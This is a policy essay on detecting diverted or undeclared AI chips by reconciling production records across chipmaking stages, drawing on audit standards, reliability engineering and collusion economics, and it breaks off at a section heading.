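# Independence between chipmaking stages and the detection of diverted AI chips

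## How can records from different manufacturing stages reveal missing AI chips?

AI chips are processors designed to train and run large AI models. Developers use them by the thousand in data centers, so the number of chips a country has roughly limits the AI systems it can train. Several researchers have therefore proposed basing an international AI agreement on chip counts. Each state would declare how many chips it has and where they are, and a verifier (the other state, or an international body) would check whether the numbers are true.

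Checks for missing AI chips can begin in the factories. A large AI chip passes through several plants before it reaches a data center, often run by different companies, and each plant keeps production records for ordinary business reasons such as billing customers, ordering material and tracking how much of its output fails. These records overlap, so a verifier can compare those from two or more stages to see whether the quantities agree, which is called reconciliation. For example, if a company records selling enough memory for a million AI chips and the plant that assembles the chips reports 950,000, a verifier who holds both records has a discrepancy of 50,000 chips to investigate.

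A verifier could also search for the chips themselves, but hidden chips are difficult to find. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that intelligence services can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip). They say it is unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. On those estimates, a state could make 50,000 H100-equivalents harder to find by spreading them over fifty or more sites. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer to track chips from manufacture onward, because fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge chips, whereas a lost chip is hard to distinguish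 from other computer hardware at a distance.

### From wafer to server

Production of the logic die, the part of the chip that does the computing, starts at a logic fab (short for fabrication plant). The fab builds many copies of one circuit on each wafer, a thin disc of silicon. After electrical tests, a saw cuts the wafer into individual dies. The fab's records count wafers started, wafers finished and, where the fab does the testing itself, good dies. A verifier with only the wafer count has to estimate the number of good dies by multiplying that count by the number of dies on a wafer and the share of dies that work, and chipmakers tend to guard that last figure.

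Most large AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is produced separately. A memory maker fabricates memory dies on separate wafers, stacks several of them and connects them vertically. It tests and sells whole stacks, so its sales records are already in the unit that the verifier cares about.

In advanced packaging, a packager mounts logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a shared base containing very fine wiring. The finished unit is called a package. The packager counts the dies and stacks it receives, the packages it finishes, and the parts spoiled in the process. The packages then go through a final test, where passes and failures are counted. Next, a manufacturer mounts the packages on boards and the boards in servers, and counts the packages it received and the servers it shipped.

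Counts of dies, memory stacks and finished packages can be checked against each other because a chip's design fixes how many dies and stacks go into each package. A packager can't change those numbers by falsifying its records, and anyone can confirm them by taking a finished package apart.

### The arithmetic of a gap

Suppose a chip has 2 logic dies and 8 HBM stacks, and nothing is lost in manufacturing. Over some period, the packager finishes 1,000,000 packages but reports only 950,000 and diverts the other 50,000 to an undeclared user. Every other plant keeps honest records.

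| Stage | Unit | Record if nothing is missing | Record when the packager hides 50,000 packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | dies shipped | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Memory | HBM stacks shipped | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 |
| Advanced packaging | packages finished | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Final test | packages tested | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Server assembly | packages received | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |

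The verifier calculates that 950,000 packages should have consumed 1,900,000 dies and 7,600,000 stacks. The fab shipped 100,000 more dies than that, and the memory maker shipped 400,000 more stacks. In general, if the fab reports D dies, the memory maker H stacks and the packager P packages, the gaps are D − 2P dies and H − 8P stacks. Dividing the first gap by 2 and the second by 8 gives two separate estimates of the number of missing packages, both 50,000 in this case.

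The agreement between the two estimates is itself some evidence of diversion. A surplus of dies alone might be warehouse stock or dies that failed a later test, and a surplus of memory stacks alone might have gone into another company's processors. A surplus of both, in exactly the ratio the chip requires, needs an explanation that covers both. Diversion would explain it, but so would a packager stocking up ahead of a busy quarter, who would buy dies and stacks in the same one-to-four ratio. The records would look identical in either case, but stockpiled parts would still be in storage, where the verifier could ask to see them.

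The verifier can also check the packager's incoming records. To balance its own books, the packager has to claim that it received only 1,900,000 dies, which contradicts the fab's record of shipping 2,000,000. If it admits to receiving all 2,000,000, it has to explain where 100,000 of them went. It can't avoid both problems without help from its suppliers.

Comparing only the last three stages in the table would not reveal the missing 50,000 packages. Final test and server assembly both truthfully recorded 950,000 because the diverted packages never reached them, and those records match the packager's false count. To detect the diversion, a verifier has to compare records from before and after the point where it happened. The position of a gap also narrows the search for whoever caused it. If the packages had disappeared between final test and server assembly instead, the die and stack counts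 would match the packager's count, and the shortfall would appear later in the chain.

Real plants spoil some of what they handle, so a gap means something only when it is larger than ordinary manufacturing losses would explain.

The 50,000 missing chips in the example are 5 percent of output. Whether that many chips matter depends on what the agreement forbids. For a rough calculation of inspection costs, Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, looked at the training runs of the time and assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 AI chips running for a year. The example falls in the middle of that range, so Baker's assumption suggests that a verifier would want to notice gaps of a few percent in an output of this size.

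### Diversion and undeclared production

Chips can go missing from a verifier's count through diversion or undeclared production, and reconciliation works much better against one than the other. Diversion means moving chips or their parts from their declared path to an undeclared use. Undeclared production means making chips, at a declared or secret plant, and never entering them in the records the verifier sees.

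Baker drew this distinction in an appendix on how a verifier could check AI chip accounts, and divided both categories further. A state could produce chips secretly by under-reporting the output of declared machines, installing undeclared machines in a declared fab, or building a secret fab. It could divert chips from data centers, from storage sites, or in transit. Baker also included diversion at the end of a chip's life, when an operator reports that it has melted down chips that still work.

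Diverted parts appear in a record made before they went missing, so a verifier can compare that count with later records and look for a shortfall. Undeclared production may leave no initial record for this comparison.

The example chip has features of both. The fab and the memory maker declared the dies and the stacks, and the packager then diverted them. The packager never entered the 50,000 packages it built from them in its production record, so the packages are undeclared production. The label matters little here because the calculation uses the counts of dies and stacks, which the fab and the memory maker recorded honestly.

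Reconciliation can also catch undeclared production, provided that the hidden chips use at least one component from a plant that records it honestly. Suppose a fab makes 2,000,000 dies, reports 1,900,000 and sends the other 100,000 to a secret packaging line. The declared packager truthfully reports 950,000 packages, so the die and package records agree. But the secret line also needs 400,000 memory stacks for its 50,000 packages. If it buys them from a memory maker that keeps honest records, that maker's total will be 8,000,000 stacks, 400,000 more than the declared packages need.

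The evidence is weaker than before because one estimate is 50,000 missing packages and the other is zero. From totals alone, the verifier can't tell whether someone hid dies or the memory went into a different product. The memory maker's customer list would help. If someone did hide dies, the list would have to show either the secret line as a buyer or an intermediary that took 400,000 stacks and has no visible use for them.

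If the secret line also has its own source of memory, the declared records balance and the method has no discrepancy to detect. The same is true if the line builds a chip that doesn't use HBM, or if all the declared plants understate their figures by matching amounts (coordinated falsification).

### Where proposals for AI agreements stand

Governments have not publicly addressed the matter. The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026 that will include an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to both governments' statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added the testing of advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither report mentions verification or chip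 counts.

Researchers proposed monitoring chip production, borrowing much of the idea from nuclear arms control. Under the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, states declare their nuclear material and international inspectors regularly check these declarations. Baker outlined a possible similar system for AI chips to illustrate that it could be done, not to recommend it as policy. States would report their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker suggested guarding against under-reporting at a declared fab by putting instruments on the machines or their power supply, continuously monitoring what passes through the fab's gates, and tracking its purchases of manufacturing materials.

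The last of these comes nearest to reconciliation. A fab that makes more chips than it declares must buy more material than its declared output needs. Baker also proposed monitoring the sales of the fab's suppliers, which would allow a second party's figures to be compared with the fab's own. However, a blank wafer can become phone chips as easily as AI chips, so a surplus of wafers cannot be converted into a number of missing AI packages the way a surplus of logic dies can. Scher and Thiergart similarly say it is unclear whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. Baker's system also works site by site, and its list of sites runs from upstream suppliers through fabs to data centers and the facilities that destroy old chips, with no separate entry for memory makers or packaging plants.

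In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart catalogued verification mechanisms and estimated how feasible each one is. For chip production, they list a registry in which key plants in the supply chain sign up with a central verifier, and fab inspections that include inventory audits and a check on whether a plant has the capacity it claims. They also list chain-of-custody documents, in which firms record each transfer and storage period of components. These documents would supply nearly everything needed for reconciliation, since they would show how many parts each firm handed to the next. The catalogue does not include adding up the figures from different stages and comparing the totals. Scher and Thiergart say there are many ways to track chip production and leave the details to future work.

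The most concrete text is Article VI of the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip plants so that every new AI chip is observed from production until it is installed in a declared data center. Monitoring would "start with fabrication" and cover the fabrication of HBM and logic chips, testing, packaging and assembly. Plants that cannot meet the tracking requirements would have to stop producing AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the monitoring methods, and even the definition of an AI chip production facility, to an annex that has yet to be written. They explain that the task is difficult because a chip's function is hard to discern from the outside. They cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving a former missile plant, though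 chips are much easier to smuggle out than missiles.

None of these texts proposes comparing stages with one another. Baker's proposal and Article VI provide for monitoring each site or stage, while Scher and Thiergart would gather custody documents but don't say what to do with the totals. The draft agreement comes close, though. Article V obliges each state to hand over a register of its larger chip clusters, with quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and to update it at least every 90 days. Broken or surplus chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction, so a state could not explain a shortfall just by saying that the missing chips were broken or surplus. Since Article VI would count dies and stacks at one end of the chain and Article V would count installed chips at the other, the comparison would require little more than a spreadsheet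 and a rule entitling the verifier to see all the figures together. That rule would fit naturally in the unwritten annex.

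## What does independence mean, and why do matching records prove little without it?

A verifier who could see every stage's figures together would still have to trust the people who wrote them. In the example so far, the packager hid 50,000 packages and every other plant kept honest records. Suppose instead that every plant joins in the hiding and reports only 95 percent of what it made.

| Stage | True output | Reported output | Parts per chip | Chips implied by the report |
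|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | 2,000,000 dies | 1,900,000 dies | 2 | 950,000 |
| Memory | 8,000,000 stacks | 7,600,000 stacks | 8 | 950,000 |
| Advanced packaging | 1,000,000 packages | 950,000 packages | 1 | 950,000 |

All the reported figures balance, even though 50,000 packages are hidden. A country that had made only 950,000 chips and reported them all would submit the same figures.

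The trick works for any fraction. Let N be the true number of chips and k the number of parts of some kind in each chip, so the plant supplying those parts makes kN of them. If it reports a fraction f of its output, its record shows fkN parts. The verifier divides by k and gets fN chips, the same answer as from every other stage that uses the same f. The verifier learns fN but cannot separate f from N. Manufacturing losses don't help, because a packager that spoils 2 percent of its memory stacks, and multiplies both its deliveries and its scrap by 0.95 in its records, still shows a loss rate of 2 percent.

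The scheme also takes little effort to run. If the verifier asks only for totals, the plants have to agree on a number only once, and each can then apply it to its own books without contacting the others again. More detailed records take more work to falsify. If the verifier asks for individual shipments, buyer and seller have to leave out the same shipments, and if it asks for serial numbers, they have to leave out the same parts. Somebody then has to keep a shared list of omissions up to date. This is tedious and leaves evidence, but companies that already exchange invoices can easily do it.

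Auditors of company accounts also face this problem. Their main rules on evidence are in International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board writes and national regulators publish in their own editions. In the current British edition, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC)'s *ISA (UK) 500* (2025), reconciliation is one of several tests from which an auditor may conclude that accounting records are "internally consistent" and agree with the financial statements. The FRC claims no more for reconciliation than that, and warns that more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Adding final test and server assembly to the table above would add two rows ending in 950,000, but if the same people control those plants too, the verifier has no more reason to believe the figure than before.

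### One truthful record

Now suppose that the memory maker leaves the scheme and reports all 8,000,000 stacks, while the fab and the packager still report 95 percent. The surplus of 400,000 stacks again reveals the 50,000 hidden packages, even though the fab's dies still match the packager's count. In the notation above, the memory record gives N and the other records give fN, so the difference is (1 − f)N, the number of hidden chips.

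So the stages don't all have to be independent of one another. Even if the fab and the packager shared an owner and a bookkeeper, a single honest memory maker would still expose any diversion they tried to hide.

An auditor faces a similar task when a company leaves unpaid bills out of its books. The FRC notes that testing the recorded bills is irrelevant to finding the omitted ones, but statements from the company's suppliers may be relevant. Similarly, a verifier looking for hidden chips could study the packager's production log without finding the packages left out of it, and would do better to start with what the packager's suppliers sold.

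The verifier can't settle the matter by majority vote, however. Two records indicate 950,000 chips and one indicates 1,000,000, and in this case the two that agree are false. Nor can the verifier assume that the third is accurate, since the memory maker may have inflated its sales figures to impress investors. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 500 (Updated October 2023), Audit Evidence* (2023), the nearly identical Irish edition of the standard, requires an auditor who gets inconsistent evidence from two sources to decide what further work would resolve the conflict and to consider how it affects the rest of the audit. The chip verifier would start with customer lists and stored parts.

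One truthful record is enough only if it comes from a stage that no chip can skip, the verifier knows how many parts go into each chip, and the record reaches the verifier directly. Each of these conditions can fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

A stage is unavoidable if every chip of the kind being counted, including hidden ones, must pass through it. Server assembly is avoidable in the example because the diverted packages never get there. A stage can be unavoidable even if chips can bypass any single company in it. Suppose two memory makers each produce 4,000,000 stacks, but one reports only 3,600,000 while the other reports truthfully. Their reports total 7,600,000 stacks, exactly enough for 950,000 packages, so the records still match even though one memory maker was honest. To rely on the memory stage, the verifier needs truthful records from every company in it.

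The chip industry's concentration helps here. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms make HBM and that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates advanced packaging. They conclude that monitoring production is feasible. With three memory makers, three truthful records cover the whole stage. But concentration also means that anyone hiding a diversion has fewer people to win over, and it is no reason by itself to believe any of the firms. Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, setting aside legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. Scher and Thiergart similarly base their feasibility estimates on strong political will, of the kind the United States showed after the attacks of September 11. Those limits are sensible for a technical study, but they leave open the legal and commercial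 question of whether a memory maker would report honestly against the wishes of its largest customer or its own government.

Memory is also unavoidable only as long as AI chips need it. Scher and colleagues list a large HBM capacity among the features that identify current AI chips, but they call this a snapshot because designs will change.

The number of parts per chip is harder to verify when a packager makes more than one model, though it looks like the safest of the three conditions because anyone can open a package and count. In the example, the packager could explain its surplus of 400,000 stacks by claiming that 100,000 of its 950,000 packages were a larger model with 12 stacks. The larger model would have used 1,200,000 stacks and the other 850,000 packages 6,800,000, for a total of 8,000,000, which would account for the whole surplus. To rule this out, the verifier needs a count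 of each model from someone other than the packager, or a random sample of finished packages. A sample of 50 would be enough, because if the packager's claim were true, the chance of finding no 12-stack package among them would be about 0.4 percent.

The last condition concerns how the record reaches the verifier. If the memory maker sends its figures to the packager, or to a ministry that compiles a national return, whoever handles them on the way can multiply them by 0.95. Auditors address this problem through external confirmation, in which a third party such as a bank or supplier replies to the auditor directly in writing. The PCAOB (2025), which oversees the auditors of public companies in the United States, has a new rule for outside information that auditors receive in electronic form through the company under audit. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, they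 must find out where the information came from and how the company receives, maintains and processes it, and carry out tests. A chip verifier could avoid most of that work by having the memory maker send it the records directly.

### What makes a record keeper independent

All of this assumes that someone at an unavoidable stage will tell the truth. A record keeper counts as independent here if it gains nothing from the concealment and the people who do gain cannot make it take part.

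Under ISA 500's general rule, evidence is more reliable when it comes from independent sources outside the organization under audit. The FRC presents this as a useful generalization with important exceptions, such as an independent source that doesn't know the subject well. The rule is still current, though the IAASB has proposed a revision of the standard. According to IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), the proposal is open for comment until December 15, 2026. It would strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is reliable, according to the summary in IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026).

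The standard deals only briefly with what makes a source independent, telling auditors to consider whether the organization could influence the information through its relationship with the source. Engineers who study why backup systems fail together have a more useful way to break down the question. They call such an event a common-cause failure, and *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, traces it to a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause reach several components. If two backup pumps share a power line, for example, a power cut is the cause and the shared line is the coupling factor. When several plants falsify records together, the cause is somebody's wish to hide chips, and the coupling factor is whatever lets that person get the matching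 records changed too.

Shared ownership is the most visible coupling factor. If one company owns both the memory maker and the packager, its managers can instruct both, so the verifier in effect has only one record. Partial ownership is harder to judge, because a large shareholder or a shared director may influence a company without being able to give it orders.

A government with the legal power to compel a private company can order it to change its returns and forbid its staff to mention the order, even if the government owns none of it. A chart of shareholdings would still show separate firms. Company auditing is a poor guide here. The FRC lists central banks and government statistics offices as examples of sources that are likely to be authoritative, which makes sense for company audits because governments rarely have a reason to make one company's accounts look better. Under a chip agreement,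 the government is the party being inspected, so its statistics office is an inside source, as is any company that must report what the government tells it to. IAASA says there may be a limitation on the scope of an audit when the auditor has no sufficient basis for judging an outside source and no other way to get the evidence. A verifier in the same position should report that it could not check the figure and should not report the figure as correct.

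A company that nobody can compel may still help with the concealment because it benefits from it. The memory maker earns money on the 400,000 stacks whether or not it reports them, and it may not want to lose the customer who bought them.

Exposure to penalties can create the opposite incentive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody for advanced chips in which the latest recorded holder is responsible for any chip that someone diverts, which gives each company a strong incentive to detect and discourage diversion. Extending this rule from chips to their parts would suit reconciliation well, because the memory maker could clear itself by proving that it delivered all 8,000,000 stacks, and the packager would then have to say where they went. But the rule also gives a company that discovers a theft on its own premises a reason to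 keep quiet, since it will be held responsible. The penalty also has to come from someone outside the scheme, because a government that ordered the diversion is unlikely to fine the companies that obeyed and may well punish one that didn't.

Finally, a falsifier needs to know what figure to match. Suppose the memory maker wants to help but has to guess, and hides 3 percent of its output while the others hide 5. It reports 7,760,000 stacks, enough for 970,000 packages, and the verifier finds a gap of 20,000. A verifier should therefore collect every company's figures before showing them to anyone. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, envisages a global registry of production volumes, technical specifications and sales records. If companies could read one another's entries before filing their own, the registry would help falsifiers to agree. Keeping the filings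 sealed until all are in costs almost nothing, but it gives little protection, because companies can settle on 5 percent in one conversation beforehand, and trading partners already know what they sold to each other.

Legal compulsion can override all the other factors. A government can order a company to report a particular number even if the company is separately owned, gains nothing from misreporting, and hasn't seen anyone else's figures. Sealed filing and penalties are useful mainly against companies that are free to choose what they report.

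### What separate decisions are worth

A small calculation shows how much it matters whether record keepers decide separately. Suppose hiding chips requires the cooperation of four record keepers, each at an unavoidable stage, so one honest record would expose the scheme. Suppose also that each would refuse with probability 0.3 and report truthfully to the verifier.

If the four decide independently, the scheme stays hidden only if all of them agree to it. The probability of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.24, so the verifier learns of the scheme 76 percent of the time. If one controller decides for all four, there is only one decision, and the verifier learns of the scheme 30 percent of the time. A verifier who thinks the two cases equally likely should put the chance of detection at the average, 53 percent.

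The same sum for other numbers of record keepers gives the following chances of exposure.

| Record keepers | Each decides separately | One controller decides | Even mixture of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 41% |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 53% |
| 8 | 94% | 30% | 62% |
| 20 | over 99% | 30% | 65% |

Extra stages soon make concealment very risky when each stage makes its own decision, but they add no risk when one controller decides for all of them. In the mixed case, the chance of exposure can never exceed 65 percent, however many stages the verifier adds, because half the time there is only one decision. The risk depends on the number of separate decisions, which may be smaller than the number of plants. If two of the four otherwise independent plants share an owner, for instance, three decisions remain and the chance of exposure falls from 76 to 66 percent.

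The calculation also shows that matching records may be weak evidence of honesty. Suppose 200 of 1,000 countries are running a scheme like this, and the records of the 800 honest countries always match. If record keepers decide separately, about 48 of the 200 schemes also produce matching records. The chance that a country with matching records is cheating is then 48 in 848, or about 6 percent, down from 20 percent before the records were compared. If one controller decides for all the record keepers in each country, 140 schemes produce matching records, and the chance is still about 15 percent.

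Even that probably overstates what matching records prove. In the model, the controller has the same 0.3 chance of refusing as anyone else, but the controller may well be the one who wants the chips hidden. Such a controller never refuses, so all 200 schemes produce matching records and the verifier's estimate stays at 20 percent.

The standard way for reliability engineers to express such dependence is the beta-factor model, which *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes as still the default in safety standards such as IEC 61508. In this model, each component's failure rate is the sum of a rate of independent failures and a rate of common-cause events that disable the whole group. Beta is the common-cause share of that sum. If joining the scheme counts as a record keeper's failure, the even mixture corresponds roughly to a beta of one half, since half of each keeper's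 chance of joining comes from a decision made for everyone.

All the inputs here are invented, and the results are sensitive to them. With a refusal probability of 0.1, four separate record keepers expose the scheme 34 percent of the time and a single controller 10 percent. With 0.5, the figures are 94 and 50 percent. Separate decisions expose the scheme more often for any probability between zero and one, but the 76 and 53 percent figures are not estimates about real chip plants.

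To estimate the inputs, a researcher would need to know how often record keepers have refused requests to falsify records, and whether the others involved in the same scheme also refused. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes a format that would suit such data, using alpha factors, which are the fractions of failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on up to the whole group. The equivalent for falsified records would be a collection of attempted schemes sorted by how many of the necessary parties cooperated.

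According to the same paper, engineers usually have a lot of information about how often components fail but very little about how often they fail together. A researcher studying falsified records would be worse off, because someone eventually notices a broken pump, while a scheme that every party joined may never be discovered. A count of known cases would therefore make full cooperation look rarer than it is.

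Without such data, the verifier could score each group of plants on the five coupling factors. Engineers estimate beta in a similar way, by adding or multiplying scores from a checklist of features known to prevent common-cause failures. The verifier's scores would depend on judgment, and scoring the plants two at a time would not be enough. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares several models of a 30-component system, all with the same dependence between any two components. In its "stressed" scenario, the average number of components that failed together at the first failure ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models. A verifier would therefore also have to check whether one person or authority could give orders to every plant in the chain.

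## When do separate parties falsify records together?

Separate companies may agree to falsify their records to match, even without a single authority ordering them to, if concealment is profitable and they can share the profit. In the running example, the packager might pay the memory maker to leave 400,000 stacks out of its sales record.

Economists call such secret agreements collusion. They have studied it mainly inside companies and between businesses and tax offices or regulators. In these settings, as in chip verification, the people who know the truth can profit by hiding it from the checker.

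### The price of a supervisor's silence

The economist Jean Tirole published the standard model of collusion in 1986. His earlier version, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), has three parties: an agent who does some work, a supervisor who watches the agent, and a principal who can't watch the agent and so relies on the supervisor's report.

Tirole gives the example of a worker who makes pieces, some of them faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces arrive. The supervisor tests a sample, so he knows roughly how many are faulty, but he may report a lower number.

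If the principal can see every payment among himself, the supervisor and the worker, he can simply pay the supervisor a fixed wage regardless of the report, which leaves the supervisor no reason to lie. He can then base the worker's pay on the report, and for the cost of the supervisor's wage he learns as much as if he had tested the sample himself.

This stops working once the worker can pay the supervisor secretly. Suppose the worker loses $100 for each reported fault. He would pay up to $100 to keep a fault out of the report, and a supervisor on a fixed wage gains from any payment. They might settle on $40, which leaves both better off. In Tirole's example, the principal can't get any information from the supervisor at any price and would do better not to hire one.

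A chip verifier who trusts the memory maker because it has nothing to gain from lying is relying on the fixed-wage solution. Even a small favor from the packager could then persuade the memory maker to lie. The favor needn't be cash, and Tirole expects that most hidden payments are not. The packager could place a larger order next year, or pay a better price for the stacks that the memory maker does declare, and either would look like ordinary business.

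Tirole's direct evidence that supervisors behave this way is fairly limited. It includes the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of a Paris accounting agency and the French tobacco monopoly. Foremen there mostly sided with their workers, and supervisors had reasons to falsify information so that the groups they monitored would get acceptable results.

The parties can also make their deal before the supervisor has looked at anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor, so there is no finding to suppress. A memory maker could similarly agree not to record serial numbers, or to sell through a distributor without asking who the final buyer is. Its staff could then answer all the verifier's questions truthfully and reveal nothing. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the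 principal can ignore this kind of deal when monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Monitoring probably meets that condition for the number of stacks sold, which the memory maker needs for its invoices anyway, but not for the identity of the final buyer.

### Outbidding the bribe

The obvious remedy is for a verifier to offer the memory maker more to disclose the diversion than the packager would pay it to stay quiet. Suppose the packager earns an extra $100 million from the diversion if it stays hidden, but pays a $200 million fine if it is discovered. Once the packages are gone, exposure would leave the packager $300 million worse off, so it would pay the memory maker up to that amount. A verifier could outbid it by offering $310 million.

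The reward works if the memory maker discovers the diversion afterward, but it has a perverse effect if the two companies plan the diversion together. The table shows what each company would earn, in millions of dollars, before any payments between them.

| What the companies do | Packager | Memory maker | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No diversion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Divert and conceal | +100 | 0 | +100 |
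| Divert and disclose, no reward | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Divert and disclose, reward of 310 | −200 | +310 | +110 |

With the reward in place, the most profitable plan is to stage a diversion, report it and split the proceeds. As Tirole points out, a supervisor and an agent who can pay each other secretly will choose whichever report brings in the most money and share it. Changing the size of the reward or the fine doesn't help, because a reward that beats the bribe must exceed the fine plus the profit from concealment. After paying the fine, the companies would still have more than concealment would have earned them.

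In Tirole's model, the supervisor becomes useful again if the principal can later observe something correlated with the true quality of the work and base the supervisor's pay on it. For chips, that later evidence could be the discovery of hidden packages in a data center or on the black market. The verifier would pay no reward, but the memory maker would be fined for any undeclared stack that turned up.

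If there is a one in four chance that the hidden packages come to light without anyone's help, the two companies make an average of 0.75 × $100 million − 0.25 × $200 million = $25 million from a concealed diversion. A fine of more than $100 million on the memory maker turns that into an expected loss. If the chance is one in a hundred, the fine has to exceed $9.7 billion, which is hard to imagine as a penalty for a supplier's incomplete sales record. Penalties on the memory maker can therefore multiply the effect of an outside source of information but not replace it.

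Secret deals are also easier to keep when the parties expect to go on dealing with each other. For this reason, Tirole argues that vertical integration, which he defines as a long-run relationship, may be undesirable for the principal. He thinks this also explains the use of outside consulting firms and the rotation of civil servants between posts. A verifier could rotate its own inspectors but not the memory makers. Only three companies make HBM, so a packager will deal with the same ones year after year.

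### Two reports of the same fact

The economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort worked out how much a principal can learn from related reports, such as a seller's and a buyer's records of the same goods, when those reporting may collude.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) models a government deciding how much of a public good to provide for two people. Each privately knows whether he values it a lot or a little, and their valuations tend to match. If the two don't collude, the government can get the truth from both at no cost by making each person's tax depend on the other's report, even if their valuations are only slightly correlated.

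For example, suppose two record keepers each observe whether output was high or low, and their observations agree 90 percent of the time. The verifier pays each of them $1 if their reports match and fines each $9 if they differ. If both report honestly, each breaks even on average, since 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0. If only one reports the opposite of what he saw, the reports match just 10 percent of the time and he loses $8 on average.

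A weaker correlation requires larger payments and charges. If honest observations agree only 60 percent of the time, the verifier has to pay $16 for a match and charge $24 for a mismatch to keep lying equally costly. The taxes in Laffont and Martimort's model likewise grow as the correlation weakens.

But if both record keepers agree to report low output every time, their reports always match and the verifier pays them for it. Similarly, Laffont and Martimort note that their own scheme leaves the two participants with no gain from taking part honestly, which gives them a reason to coordinate their answers.

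When the two people can collude, how well the government does depends heavily on whether each can check what the other knows. Laffont and Martimort compare the two cases when valuations almost always agree. If the colluders can't check, the government can still do nearly as well as if it knew everything. It provides nothing when the two reports differ, and this threat is enough to break up the coalition. The government loses little by this policy because honest reports rarely differ. If the colluders can check, the government does much worse. It then does best by providing the same amount unless both people report a high valuation, which means ignoring much of the information in their reports.

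The buyer and the seller of a memory stack can falsify records together more easily because both have the invoice and the delivery note, so each can check what the other is hiding. The fab and the memory maker both sell to the packager but not to each other, so the fab has no invoice showing how many stacks the memory maker shipped. If the packager asks both to report 95 percent of their output, each has to trust that the other will do it, and a heavy fine for any mismatch gives each a reason to hesitate. Agreement between the fab's and the memory maker's records is therefore better evidence that the records are accurate than agreement between either company's records and the packager's.

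This advantage disappears if the two suppliers show each other their accounts. The argument for it also rests on an analogy. Laffont and Martimort expect many of their lessons to hold for other problems, such as auctions and the regulation of competing firms, but their model, with two people and two possible valuations, leaves out most of what happens in a supply chain.

### How many people know

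Both models treat each party as a single decision-maker. But a memory maker employs thousands of people, and any of them who knows about a false record could reveal it.

Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2015), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, use this to explain why most people in rich countries pay their taxes even though tax offices audit few people and impose fairly low penalties. Much of the reason is that employers and banks report people's incomes directly to the tax office. Kleven and colleagues cite a US tax authority estimate that people evade tax on 56 percent of personal income when there is little or no such reporting and on less than 5 percent when there is a lot.

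An employer and an employee could defeat third-party wage reporting by agreeing to report a lower wage and sharing the tax they save. If such deals were easy to keep, the reports would be useless. Kleven and colleagues argue that large firms can't keep them, because they need accurate records to run the business and many employees use those records. Any one of these employees might reveal the true figures after a quarrel with the boss, out of conscience, for a reward, or by accident in front of an inspector. The argument requires both many employees and accurate records, since an employee without documents could accuse the firm but not prove it.

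A scheme is less likely to stay secret as more people know about it. If each informed person has a 1 percent chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that n people keep the secret that year is 0.99^n.

| People who know | Secret survives a year, 1% risk each | Secret survives a year, 0.1% risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | over 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | under 1% | 61% |

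These risks are invented. The independence assumption fails if everyone fears the same punishment or if one party controls all the record keepers. Kleven and colleagues support their argument with data showing that tax compliance rises with firm size, both across countries and across firms within a country. That fits the theory, but large firms differ from small ones in many other ways.

For chips, it matters how many people could recognize the false report, and they may be far fewer than those who know the true output. Unlike an employee, who knows her own wage and can often find out what her employer reported, a technician at a memory plant may know roughly how many stacks the plant makes but probably never sees what it declares to the verifier. If a manager lowers the annual total by 5% in a spreadsheet, perhaps five people know, and the scheme belongs in the first row of the table.

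A verifier can make falsification harder to keep secret by asking for working records, such as test logs and shipping lists, instead of annual totals. To deceive the verifier, the company would have to falsify documents that many people use every day or keep a second set, and either would bring more people into the secret. The verifier could also require each plant to post its declared totals where the staff can read them, so that anyone who knows the real output would see the difference. Posting the totals inside the plant would reveal less to competitors than publishing them.

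People outside the company may also notice false records. Kleven and colleagues mention that clients, shareholders and lenders share a firm's information too. A publicly listed memory maker that hid 400,000 stacks from the verifier would also have to hide the revenue from its shareholders, or publish accounts that don't match its declaration.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

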